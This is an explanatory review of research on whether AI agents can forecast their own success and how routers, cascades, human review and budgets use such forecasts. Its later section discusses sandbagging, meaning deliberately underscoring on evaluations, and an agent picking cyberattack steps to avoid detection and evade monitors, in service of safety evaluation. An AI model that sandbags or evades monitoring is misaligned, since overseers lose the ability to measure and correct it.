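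An error in the forecast changes the decision only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. Suppose G and L are both $1 for the ten tasks in the scoring example. With its original forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the agent accepts all ten tasks, solves four and loses $2. With the corrected forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2, it accepts only the five in the better group, solves three and earns $1. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the tasks, and it helps only because that ranking already separated the two groups. A constant forecast of 0.4 is just as well calibrated, but an agent using it would decline every task and earn nothing.

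### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested how models decide whether to accept a task by offering each one a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it didn't, so a model would maximize its average profit by accepting only when its chance of success was above 0.5. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined in the same reply. Earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the prompt. The instructions also included a warning that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

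To give every model the same odds, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 different sequences, and the researchers ran every sequence once. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer is

½a − ½b.

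Accepting everything, declining everything and choosing at random all earn nothing on average. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its average forecast only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start. Experience didn't help every capable model this much, and Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the end.

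The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since their AUROC improved slightly at best. For example, a hypothetical model that accepts 98% of the solvable contracts and 94% of the unsolvable ones earns 2 cents per offer. If it raises its cutoff and accepts 70% and 40% instead, it earns 15 cents per offer, even if it ranks the contracts as before. Its forecasts are informative in both cases, but almost all of them are above the original cutoff, so at that cutoff they have little effect on which contracts it accepts.

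Barkan and colleagues also examined whether the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the cutoff in forecast chance of success that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These cutoffs accounted for nearly all of the decisions. They also implied that the models were risk-averse, requiring more than a 50% chance of success to accept an even bet. Someone who minds losing a dollar twice as much as they like gaining one would require a 2/3 chance. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally given their forecasts, and lost money because the forecasts were too high.

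That conclusion is plausible, but the test isn't very demanding. If a model accepts 95% of its offers, a cutoff of zero already accounts for 95% of its decisions. The apparent risk aversion might also come from overconfident forecasts. A model that accepts only when it states at least an 80% chance of success might be risk-averse, or its choices might reflect that its success rate is usually about 50% when it states 80%. In the second case, its decisions would rest on a better estimate than the one it states.

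The contracts were also easier to sort than ordinary work because each task had been either solved by all the models or failed by all of them. A model could therefore choose well by judging general difficulty, without any information about its own strengths. Models also got feedback on whether they could do the work only for contracts they accepted, so a model that became too cautious would get no evidence that it had.

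### Choosing between two models

Declining a task is a poor choice if another model could do it. Suppose a success is worth 100. A cheap model costs 1 per attempt and succeeds with probability p, while a strong one costs 10 and succeeds 90% of the time. Using the strong model is worth 90 − 10 = 80 on average. Using the cheap model is worth 100p − 1, which is more than 80 only if p is above 0.81. If the cheap model forecasts 0.85 for a task on which its true chance is 0.50, a router that relies on the forecast will choose it and get 49 on average instead of 80.

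A cascade tries the cheap model first and calls the strong one only if the result looks wrong. If a perfect checker catches every failure, and the strong model's chance is still 90% after the cheap model has failed, the cascade is worth

100p + (1 − p) × 80 − 1 = 79 + 20p.

For p = 0.50, this is 89. The cascade is better than going straight to the strong model whenever p is above 0.05, so with a perfect checker there is little need for a forecast.

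Coding agents are far from perfect checkers, so the last row of the table assumes one that accepts all correct work but also 62% of failures. That rate is in line with the share of failed repairs that received high estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

| Choice | Average value if p = 0.50 | Average value if p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 49 | 84 |
| Strong model only | 80 | 80 |
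| Cascade, perfect checker | 89 | 96 |
| Cascade, checker misses 62% of failures | 64 | 89 |

With the poor checker, the cascade is worse than the strong model at p = 0.50 but better at p = 0.85, so the best choice again depends on p. At p = 0.50, the cascade is worth using only if the checker catches more than about three quarters of the failures.

The assumption about the strong model also matters, because tasks that the cheap model fails are likely to be hard for the strong one too. If the strong model succeeds on every task the cheap one can solve but on only 80% of the others, its overall success rate at p = 0.50 is still 90%, but the cascade with a perfect checker falls from 89 to 84. A cascade also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which isn't true of an agent that can delete files.

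### Where routers get their estimates

Early systems for choosing between models didn't use self-forecasts. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known examples, both of which rely on an outside predictor. RouteLLM chooses between a weak and a strong model before either has answered, using a router trained on people's preferences between answers. FrugalGPT is a cascade that uses a learned rule after each answer to decide whether to stop or call another model.

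*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (2024) presents Self-REF, a method that uses the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right. The model first answers a set of training questions, and each answer is labelled with a special token, "confident" if it is right and "unconfident" if it is wrong. Fine-tuning then trains the model to produce the right answers and the matching tokens, but not to repeat its wrong answers. A router can use the probabilities of the two tokens after each new answer to pass doubtful questions to a stronger model. Because the estimate comes after the answer, the first model must always answer the question before the system can choose whether to pass it on.

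A self-forecast would be made before the attempt, as in RouteLLM, and would come from the model itself, as in Self-REF. It would save the time and compute of a wasted attempt, which are small for a single answer but can be large for an agent. An outside predictor with data on many of the agent's past results could also make the forecast, and the router could use either one as long as it is accurate.

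### Handing finished work to a person

When errors are serious, a task not left to the agent often goes to a person. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much human review different agents would need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 agent systems 750 clinical audits, such as searching a patient's records to decide whether a kidney injury had followed a CT scan within 48 hours. Each agent reported a verdict and its confidence. A rule accepted every report at or above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician.

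If the rule accepts a share c of the reports, a share a of those are right, and the clinician gets a share h of the others right, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that h was 0.9. They chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases, aiming for 81% reliability to leave a margin above the 76% target. They then tested the threshold on the other half, where an agent qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%. In the table, accuracy and AUROC come from the first half and the other two columns from the second.

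| Agent's model | Accuracy without review | AUROC of confidence | Sent to review | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% |
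| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% (did not qualify) |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Even so, the published figures imply that about 78% of GPT-5.4's accepted reports were right, compared with about 84% of Sonnet 5's.

Reliability rose partly because clinicians did some of the agents' work. If clinicians had reviewed the same number of randomly chosen reports, and the agents had been as accurate on the second half as on the first, reliability would have been about 78% for Sonnet 5 and 80% for GPT-5.4. By this estimate, using confidence to choose the reports added about eight points for Sonnet 5 and three for GPT-5.4.

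A good ranking is hard to use when an agent's forecasts take only a few different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the reliability target could be met only by reviewing everything. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC of all 16 systems but needed nearly twice as much review as MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold gave far more reliability than the target required.

The assumption about clinicians is more worrying, because the rule sends them the cases the agent was least sure about, and these may be hard for people too. Sonnet 5 would still have qualified if clinicians got only 68% of those cases right, but GPT-5.4 would have qualified only if they got at least 81% right. The rule also didn't reduce the cost of running the agents, because they had finished every audit before it used their confidence. A self-forecast made before each audit could have saved some of that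 cost, if it ranked the cases nearly as well as the later confidence did.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces stated confidence with a record of similar cases. Three models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system finds past debates in which the models' combined support for the leading answers was similar, and checks how often the leading answer was right. It lowers that rate to allow for differences between the cases and for the limited sample size, and answers without review only if the result is high enough. On the benchmarks where it acted, it answered up to 84% of the questions, and its accuracy on answered questions was up to 96%.

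The user sets a limit on how often the system may act and be wrong, and the system subtracts large safety margins from it. With at most 512 similar cases, the published settings subtract at least 0.077 for sample size alone and another 0.05 for other problems, so the system can't act at all unless the user permits an error rate of about 12.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, always giving the debate's final answer would be wrong only about 5% of the time, so any limit that lets the system act is too loose to be useful. In the same study, simple confidence thresholds tuned separately for each benchmark could select answers of similar quality.

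### Whether help would make a difference

A low chance of success is not always a reason to pass on a task. In the routing example, let q be the strong model's chance on a particular task instead of a fixed 0.9. The strong model costs 9 more, so it is the better choice only if

100 × (q − p) > 9.

A cheap model that will fail at a task half the time should still keep it if the model it could pass the task to would succeed only 55% of the time. A self-forecast estimates the cheap model's chance of success but not the other model's. KnowNo and S-ATLAS avoid this problem by assuming that the person a robot asks always knows the right option.

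Kiyani and colleagues base the decision to ask for help on the value of support, which is the probability that help would make the agent's output materially better. They prove that, for a given rate of missed opportunities, an agent asks as rarely as possible if it asks whenever this probability is above a suitable cutoff. A missed opportunity is a case where the agent worked alone but help would have materially improved its output.

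In practice, an agent only finds out whether help was useful if it asks, just as the models in the contract experiment only found out about the tasks they accepted. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose a method that asks for help at random in a small share of the cases below the cutoff. When help makes a difference, the method lowers the cutoff by a large step if the case was below it and raises the cutoff by a small step if the case was above it. Otherwise, the cutoff stays the same. Over time, these adjustments bring the share of missed opportunities close to a target the user has chosen, though many of the random requests will be unnecessary.

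The method was tested with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of task. In a medical task, help meant more information about the patient, and in a planning task it meant the location of objects in a home. In a third task, it meant a database query. In a math task, it meant guidance from a stronger model on the step the agent was unsure about, which is a simple case of delegating part of the work.

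For comparison, the researchers let each model decide after its first attempt whether to get help. They then set the method's target to the same rate of missed opportunities, so that the two approaches would differ only in how often they asked for help. A score learned from a numerical summary of the prompt led to fewer requests than the model's own decisions in all 12 combinations of model and task. Using the model's own confidence as the score led to fewer requests in some combinations and far more in others.

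The experiment shows that a user who keeps a record of when help was useful can do better than one who leaves the decision to the model. It doesn't establish that the models lacked the relevant knowledge, because the learned score improved with feedback from every request, while the models deciding for themselves got none.

### Spending a fixed budget

An engineer with hundreds of bugs and a limited number of tokens can use forecasts to decide which bug the agent should try next, or to stop runs that are likely to fail and use the tokens elsewhere. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these strategies using repeated runs of the study's two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 500 coding tasks. At each step of a simulation, a program picked an unsolved task, drew one of the recorded runs on that task at random, and subtracted the tokens that run had used from a fixed budget.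 The researchers counted how many tasks the program solved before the budget ran out.

A task that is less likely to succeed can be the better one to try next if it uses far fewer tokens. A task with an 80% chance that takes 100,000 tokens gives 0.8 expected successes per 100,000 tokens, while one with a 30% chance that takes 20,000 tokens gives 1.5. The program therefore ranked tasks by the chance of success divided by the average number of tokens used. It took the chance of success from the other model's results, which makes it an outside estimate rather than a self-forecast.

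| How the program chose tasks for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tasks solved with 2 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Each task in turn | 53.0 |
| Other model's success rate, divided by cost | 166.6 |
| The same, updated after every run | 162.0 |
| True success rate, divided by cost | 172.9 |

The updating version treats the other model's results as if they were the first model's own, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the other model solved a task in eight of ten runs, the starting estimate is 9/12, or 75%, and each new run changes it. Learning from new runs is more useful when the starting estimates are poor. Misleading estimates can be worse than none. For Qwen3-Coder, which used a different scaffold from the models that supplied the estimates, the program solved 46.1 tasks with borrowed estimates and 52.5 without them.

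Stopping runs early worked much less well than choosing tasks by their estimated value. In these simulations, the Automata monitor judged each of Laguna-XS.2's runs after five turns, and only the tokens a stopped run had already used counted against the budget. On 250 held-out tasks, the program that relied on stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the one that chose by value, and did no better than a program that took each task in turn and never stopped a run. Adding the monitor to the program that chose by value lowered the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

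The researchers then simulated monitors of different quality to find how good one must be for stopping runs early to help. For Laguna-XS.2, the threshold was a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real monitors score far lower so early in a run. For Qwen3-Coder, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens. When tokens are scarce, a program that chooses tasks well probably uses most of them on tasks that seldom fail, so few runs are worth stopping.

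These results probably overstate what an engineer could achieve with new bugs, because the program had each task's average cost from the complete record and another model's results for every task. A self-forecast could replace the other model's results, since it only has to distinguish between tasks. But the two models' success rates were so closely correlated that a coding agent's stated forecasts would probably have to improve a great deal to work as well.

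### Interventions that do harm

Some systems try to rescue a failing run instead of stopping it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. On tasks it hadn't seen, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

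An intervention can save a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Let f be the agent's failure rate without interventions, r the share of failures that the interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate changes by

f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive only if f > d/(r + d). This has the same form as the rule for accepting a task, with r in place of the gain and d in place of the loss. The accuracy of the critic doesn't appear in it directly, because a correct warning is useless if the agent can't act on it.

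Vasudev and colleagues ran three agents with and without the critic. They tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without a correction to the critic's calibration. The table shows the success rate without interventions and with the best of the four versions.

| Agent's model | HotpotQA questions | GAIA assistant tasks | ALFWorld chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
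| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Even with the most favorable version, no agent did better on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than 25 points on each. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after only 12% of interventions, compared with 25% for GLM-4.7. The interventions helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents failed most of the time and had few successes to lose. According to Vasudev and colleagues, even a critic that predicted failures perfectly would have raised success by at most four to eight points.

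The critic's AUROC may also partly reflect task difficulty, because the researchers computed it over steps from many runs of only 21 tasks and don't report a within-task score.

The recommendation is to measure the failure rate f, along with r and d, in a pilot of 50 tasks before turning interventions on. In the pilot for Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, f was 89%, r was about 12% and d was about 56%. The failure rate was above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%, so the rule correctly predicted that interventions would help.

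An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next without any intervention. Comparing one run with another counts these changes as recoveries and disruptions, which inflates the estimates of r and d. The difference between the two overall success rates doesn't have this problem. But with 50 tasks and an 11% success rate, the disruption rate depends on only the five or six tasks that the agent could solve without the intervention. A 50-task pilot can reveal a loss of 25 points, but it is too small to confirm a gain of three.

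## Does competence require an accurate self-forecast?

In the repair study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro fixed 22 of the 100 bugs, even though it was heavily overconfident and its forecasts barely separated the repairs it could complete from those it couldn't. An agent can therefore solve hard tasks without being able to state an accurate self-forecast.

Someone who says that competence requires an accurate self-forecast could instead mean that training an agent to solve hard tasks tends to give it one as a by-product. They could also mean that an agent needs one before people can rely on it to work without supervision.

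### Choosing whether to act

Even an agent that has to attempt every task must choose between methods. Suppose one way of fixing a bug has a 70% chance of working and another has a 40% chance, independently of each other. If the agent can test its work, undo it and try the other method, its chance of success is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, whichever method it tries first. If it has time for only one attempt, it needs to know which method is better, but an agent that overestimates the chances as 99% and 95% will still choose correctly. Solving a task therefore requires at most a ranking of methods, and only when the agent can't try them all.

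The predicted probability of success matters once the agent can decline the task. Barkan and colleagues argue that predicting success is essential where failure has serious consequences, because an agent then has to know when not to act. For example, an agent that converts a company's only copy of a database to a new format can't undo a bad conversion, and checking afterward would only confirm the damage. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −9, an agent with a 95% chance of success should go ahead, because it would gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average. An agent with a 60% chance would lose 3.0 on average and should decline.

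The database is the same in both cases, so a description of the task can't settle the decision. A good decision requires an estimate of how likely the particular agent is to succeed, but the agent doesn't have to make that estimate itself. An engineer who has watched it convert 200 similar databases could do so, and let it start only when its record is good enough.

### Estimates from outside the agent

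An outside predictor can account for which agent is acting. Ge and colleagues split each coding agent's ability into a part for its language model and a part for its scaffold. On held-out SWE-bench Verified results, this version had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.945 for a model fitted to all the results. On GSO, the figures were 0.810 and 0.920. These predictions rely on other results for the same tasks, so they don't show how well the method would work on new tasks. But *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) reports that fixed properties of the patch, the repository and the prompt predict success.

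For questions with right and wrong answers, a record of many models' results may predict a model's correctness better than a record of its own results alone. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao et al., 2025) trained one language model to predict the correctness of many others. That model predicted the others' correctness as well as its own. It also predicted correctness better than models trained only on their own results, and better than the stated confidence of much larger models.

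A separate model can also check an answer before anyone acts on it. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings (statements of what a court decided) each passage was citing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one, so that the right answer was "none of these". Six chatbot-style models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The most cautious alternative was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30% of them, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that listed the correct holding, compared with under 8% for each chatbot-style model.

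Demir then accepted answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate of the six, only when a decision model agreed. This halved its wrong citations but sent more cases to a person for review. The method works because a wrong citation does no harm until a lawyer files it. It would not help with the database, where the agent's first action can do the damage.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on safety engineering to argue that a reliable system should recognize when it is likely to fail. One of their examples is the US nuclear regulator, which models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Because the regulator makes this forecast rather than the reactor, the example supports having an estimate and acting on it, but provides little evidence about whether the system itself should hold the estimate.

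Outside estimates are weakest when there are no past outcomes to learn from, as with a new kind of task or a newly released model. Trained self-forecasts also depend on past outcomes. The probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted on trivia were close to useless on math word problems. An agent has an advantage over outside forecasters on an unfamiliar task only if it has information about itself that they lack and can apply it without new labels. So far, the best evidence of such information is the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on some factual questions but not on math.

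Self-forecasts and outside forecasts are also not clearly distinct. Kaddour and colleagues used one agent to forecast the work of another built on the same model, so the forecaster had access to everything the model had learned, and the worker didn't have to make a forecast. An engineer can use a second agent this way whenever there is time to stop and ask. The working agent needs its own estimate only when it faces a risky decision that nobody anticipated and it can't consult anyone first.

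### Whether training produces a self-forecast

An agent that wastes its budget on hopeless methods will fail more often, so training that rewards success should favor agents that recognize promising methods. This is a reason to expect some ability to rank methods, but not an ability to judge which tasks to decline. Under an ordinary reward for correct results, a failure scores no lower than a refusal, so the best policy is to attempt every task, which an agent can do without knowing its chances. Forecasting its chances on each task could increase an agent's reward only if training penalized failure or made tasks compete for a shared budget.

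The record fits this account. More capable models have mostly not been better at predicting which tasks they would complete. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks, and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. They measured how well an agent predicts its own success as one minus the Brier score. For an agent that always forecasts its average success rate r, this equals

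1 − r(1 − r),

which is 0.75 when r is 0.5 and 0.91 when r is 0.9. An agent can therefore improve on this measure just by solving more tasks, without getting any better at telling which ones it will fail. Even with this help, overall reliability, which also includes consistency and robustness, rose only slightly.

Claude models are the main exception. Barkan and colleagues found that the more capable ones tended to be better at ranking short programming tasks by their likelihood of success, so competence and self-forecasting can improve together. The Llama and GPT models didn't show this trend, though they should have if training for competence caused it. Something else in how Anthropic trains its models could explain the difference.

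A stronger reply is that models have estimates they don't report. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that a model's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question contained more information about confidence than its token probabilities or its stated confidence did. A poor stated forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model has no estimate. But the experiment measured activations when the model was about to choose among four options, so it doesn't show that an agent has a hidden estimate of whether it will finish a repair 70 tool calls later.

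### Forecasting the world and forecasting oneself

Some agents become more competent by making forecasts before they act. One test of whether these are self-forecasts is whether the correct forecast would change if a different agent did the work.

Agents that design machine-learning programs usually test each idea by running it, which can take up to nine hours. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could choose the better of two programs without running either (*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, 2026). The models read the task, both programs and a report on the data. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program would have been right 50.8% of the time. On a smaller set of pairs, removing the report lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 61.3% to 56.7%, so part of its success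 came from matching the program to the data.

Zheng and colleagues used these predictions in an agent called FOREAGENT, which drafts many programs and runs only the promising ones. It explored 3.2 times as many programs as a standard agent, reached good results six times as fast and ended up performing 6% better. Forecasts only moderately better than chance were useful because each test took so long to run. But these are forecasts about the world rather than about the agent itself, since a finished program's score doesn't depend on who wrote it or who is predicting, and the programs in the experiment came from agents built on other models.

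*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. Given a command to run a Python script, for example, such a model might predict that the script will run out of memory, and generate the resulting error message. The team trained the models on more than ten million recorded interactions and found that this training made agents better on seven benchmarks. They also cite a 2025 proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalize across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a model of its world. The proof is the best support for the idea that competence requires some kind of forecasting.

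A model of the world is only half of a self-forecast. Let π be the probability that the agent chooses a particular action given everything so far, and let W be the probability of a particular response from the environment. The agent's chance of success is then

P(success) = Σ [product of π × W over all steps of the run],

where the sum covers every possible run that ends in success. World-model training improves an agent's knowledge of W, but the agent's chance of success also depends on π, which describes its own behavior.

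In principle, an agent could get the rest by simulation. It already produces its own actions, so it could simulate a task many times with predicted responses and count the successes. Training for competence may therefore provide both things a self-forecast needs. In practice, each simulated run would take about as much reasoning as a real one, and errors in the predicted responses would accumulate. If each predicted response had an independent 98% chance of being right, a 70-step run would have only a 24% chance of containing no error (0.98⁷⁰). The agent would also have to recognize whether each run had succeeded. An outsider with a copy of the agent could run the same simulation.

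### When information doesn't guide the action

A self-forecast is useful to an agent only if it affects what the agent does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the connection between information and action in a simple game. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers fitted probes to estimate from its activations where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each possible position. The belief-action gap is

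gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken),

with both expected values computed from the beliefs that the probes read. A gap of zero means that the agent did the best it could by its own lights.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes decoded its position less accurately after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from clearer information about where it was. However, the inferred values predicted 45% of the model's actions after reasoning but only 29% of its immediate actions, where guessing among four directions would get 25%. Part of the larger gap before reasoning may therefore only reflect a poor estimate of what the model valued.

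The model's answers to questions about the game provide more direct evidence. In three cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. As it reasoned, it switched 161 times from preferring one of the best actions to preferring a worse one, and in 66 of those cases all six of its reports about the current state were correct. Adding a sentence to its reasoning in favor of its second choice usually changed its decision. But pushing its activations in a direction associated with a different action produced the intended action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

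This work involved one small model in one grid and didn't address the model's own chance of success. Still, it shows why a probe's success at predicting failure from an agent's activations isn't evidence that the agent will act more cautiously.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions. Models earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for declining to answer, while the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100. By the rule for accepting a task, this raises the confidence a model needs before answering from 9% to 99%. The models still answered almost everything, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

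A simple program that applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least 10 points, it raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had useful information and failed to use it. But all ten scores were still negative, and a program that declined every question would have scored zero, so much of the gain on these questions must have come from answering less.

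Barkan and colleagues concluded that models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts. But their contracts always offered the same stakes, so they couldn't show whether a model would become more cautious as the penalty for failure grew. Models' decisions also depend on the instructions. In *Causal Evidence*, models received a confidence threshold instead of a penalty, and they declined more questions as the threshold rose. Gemma 3 27B did so only after the researchers had tried 20 rewordings. With the original prompt, it declined fewer than 5% of questions at any threshold below 80%.

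Even when models decline questions, they may not decline the ones they would get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 85% of the factual questions it had earlier got wrong, but also 65% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 17% and 14%. An outside rule that converts forecasts into decisions can help when a model fails to act on good forecasts, but not when the forecasts are a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

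### What counts as a self-model

An agent that can read a task could judge that one bug is harder than another, even with no information about its own abilities, its record or which model it is. That judgment would have been enough to choose well among the contracts that Barkan and colleagues offered. But without that information, the agent wouldn't know its overall success rate or which tasks suit it unusually well or badly.

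If an agent's forecasts are poorly calibrated, a user can set a threshold from past results instead. It is harder to make up for an agent's ignorance of its own particular strengths, but that knowledge may be worth little when agents are alike. The two open models in the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, for example, did well and badly on much the same tasks. The knowledge would matter more for an agent with unusual strengths, or for one choosing which tasks to give to a different agent.

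One could object that the threshold is a kind of self-knowledge. The threshold in KnowNo, the system that tells a robot when to ask for help, came from the scores that a language model had given to the right options in past cases, so it is specific to that model and would be wrong for a different one. If a self-model is any stored quantity that depends on a system's past performance and controls its behavior, the threshold is a self-model consisting of one number.

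On that definition, it is nearly trivial that reliable unsupervised use requires a self-model, because nobody could justify relying on an agent without some evidence about how it performs. A stricter definition would require a representation that varies by task and changes when the agent gains a tool or loses half its budget. KnowNo's cutoff does neither, but it can still keep errors below a chosen rate on familiar tasks, so reliable use doesn't always require a self-model in this stricter sense. The two definitions also locate the self-model differently, since the cutoff belongs to the program around the language model and the model never receives it as input.

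### Better forecasts and harmful actions

The rule for accepting a task also applies to harmful ones. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone has told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more dangerous. If defenders shut the agent down after its first failure, an agent that chooses steps with a 50% chance of success will complete three in a row 12.5% of the time. One that can pick out steps with a 90% chance will do so 73% of the time, even if it is no better at carrying out any particular step.

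Accurate self-forecasts could also help a model sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its true level on a test to hide its abilities. To get 40 questions right, a model might seriously attempt 50 that it expects to answer with 80% accuracy. If its real accuracy is 60%, it will get only 30. Barkan and colleagues expect overconfident models to miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly. They suggest measuring self-forecasts on tasks in which a model tries to evade a monitoring system.

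Misuse by a human attacker and misbehavior by the agent itself call for different precautions. An attacker can use an outside predictor trained on the agent's past runs, so preventing the agent from forecasting its own success would give limited protection against misuse. An agent acting against its developers' wishes would have to make the forecast itself or get access to one. In that case, keeping estimates in a separate program that the agent can't read is safer than training the agent to produce them.

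### Removing the forecast

A researcher could test what a self-forecast contributes by removing it and measuring how many tasks the agent still completes. Just not asking the agent for a percentage isn't enough, because the agent might still use an estimate it never states.

*Causal Evidence* comes closest to such a test. The researchers took questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly and compared its activations on the 25 where it was more confident with those on the 25 where it was less confident. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked on 500 other questions that it could answer or decline.

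| | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 14 | 43 |

The change made the model answer far more often but had little effect on its accuracy when it did. Raising its confidence doesn't seem to have damaged its knowledge, since *Reported Confidence* gives the same model an accuracy of 53.8% on similar questions when it had to answer all of them. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the two versions do about equally well, with the original scoring 6 per 100 questions and the more confident version 7. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the more confident version does much worse, scoring −79 compared with −21 for the original.

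This experiment shifted confidence up or down but didn't remove it, and the model was choosing an answer, not predicting the outcome of a long task. An experiment on agents could start with a probe that predicts success from the activations h at the end of the prompt. If w is the probe's direction and score(h) is the distance along it, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − score(h) × w/‖w‖.

Every task then gets a score of zero, as if the agent made the same forecast each time. The information may remain elsewhere in the activations, so the researcher would have to train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat the procedure until no probe could predict success. The researcher would also have to do this at later steps, because the agent could form a new estimate as it worked. Removing a random direction from the activations of a control group of agents would show how much damage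 the procedure does by itself.

The agents would then work under three conditions. In the first, they would have to attempt every task but could run tests and undo mistakes. If they completed as many tasks as the control group, solving tasks wouldn't depend on the forecast. In the second, failures would sharply reduce their earnings, but they could decline tasks. Losing the forecast should lower earnings most in this condition. The third would be the same as the second, except that the prompt would include an outside predictor's estimate. If this restored the lost earnings, the agents would need access to a forecast but wouldn't have to produce it themselves.

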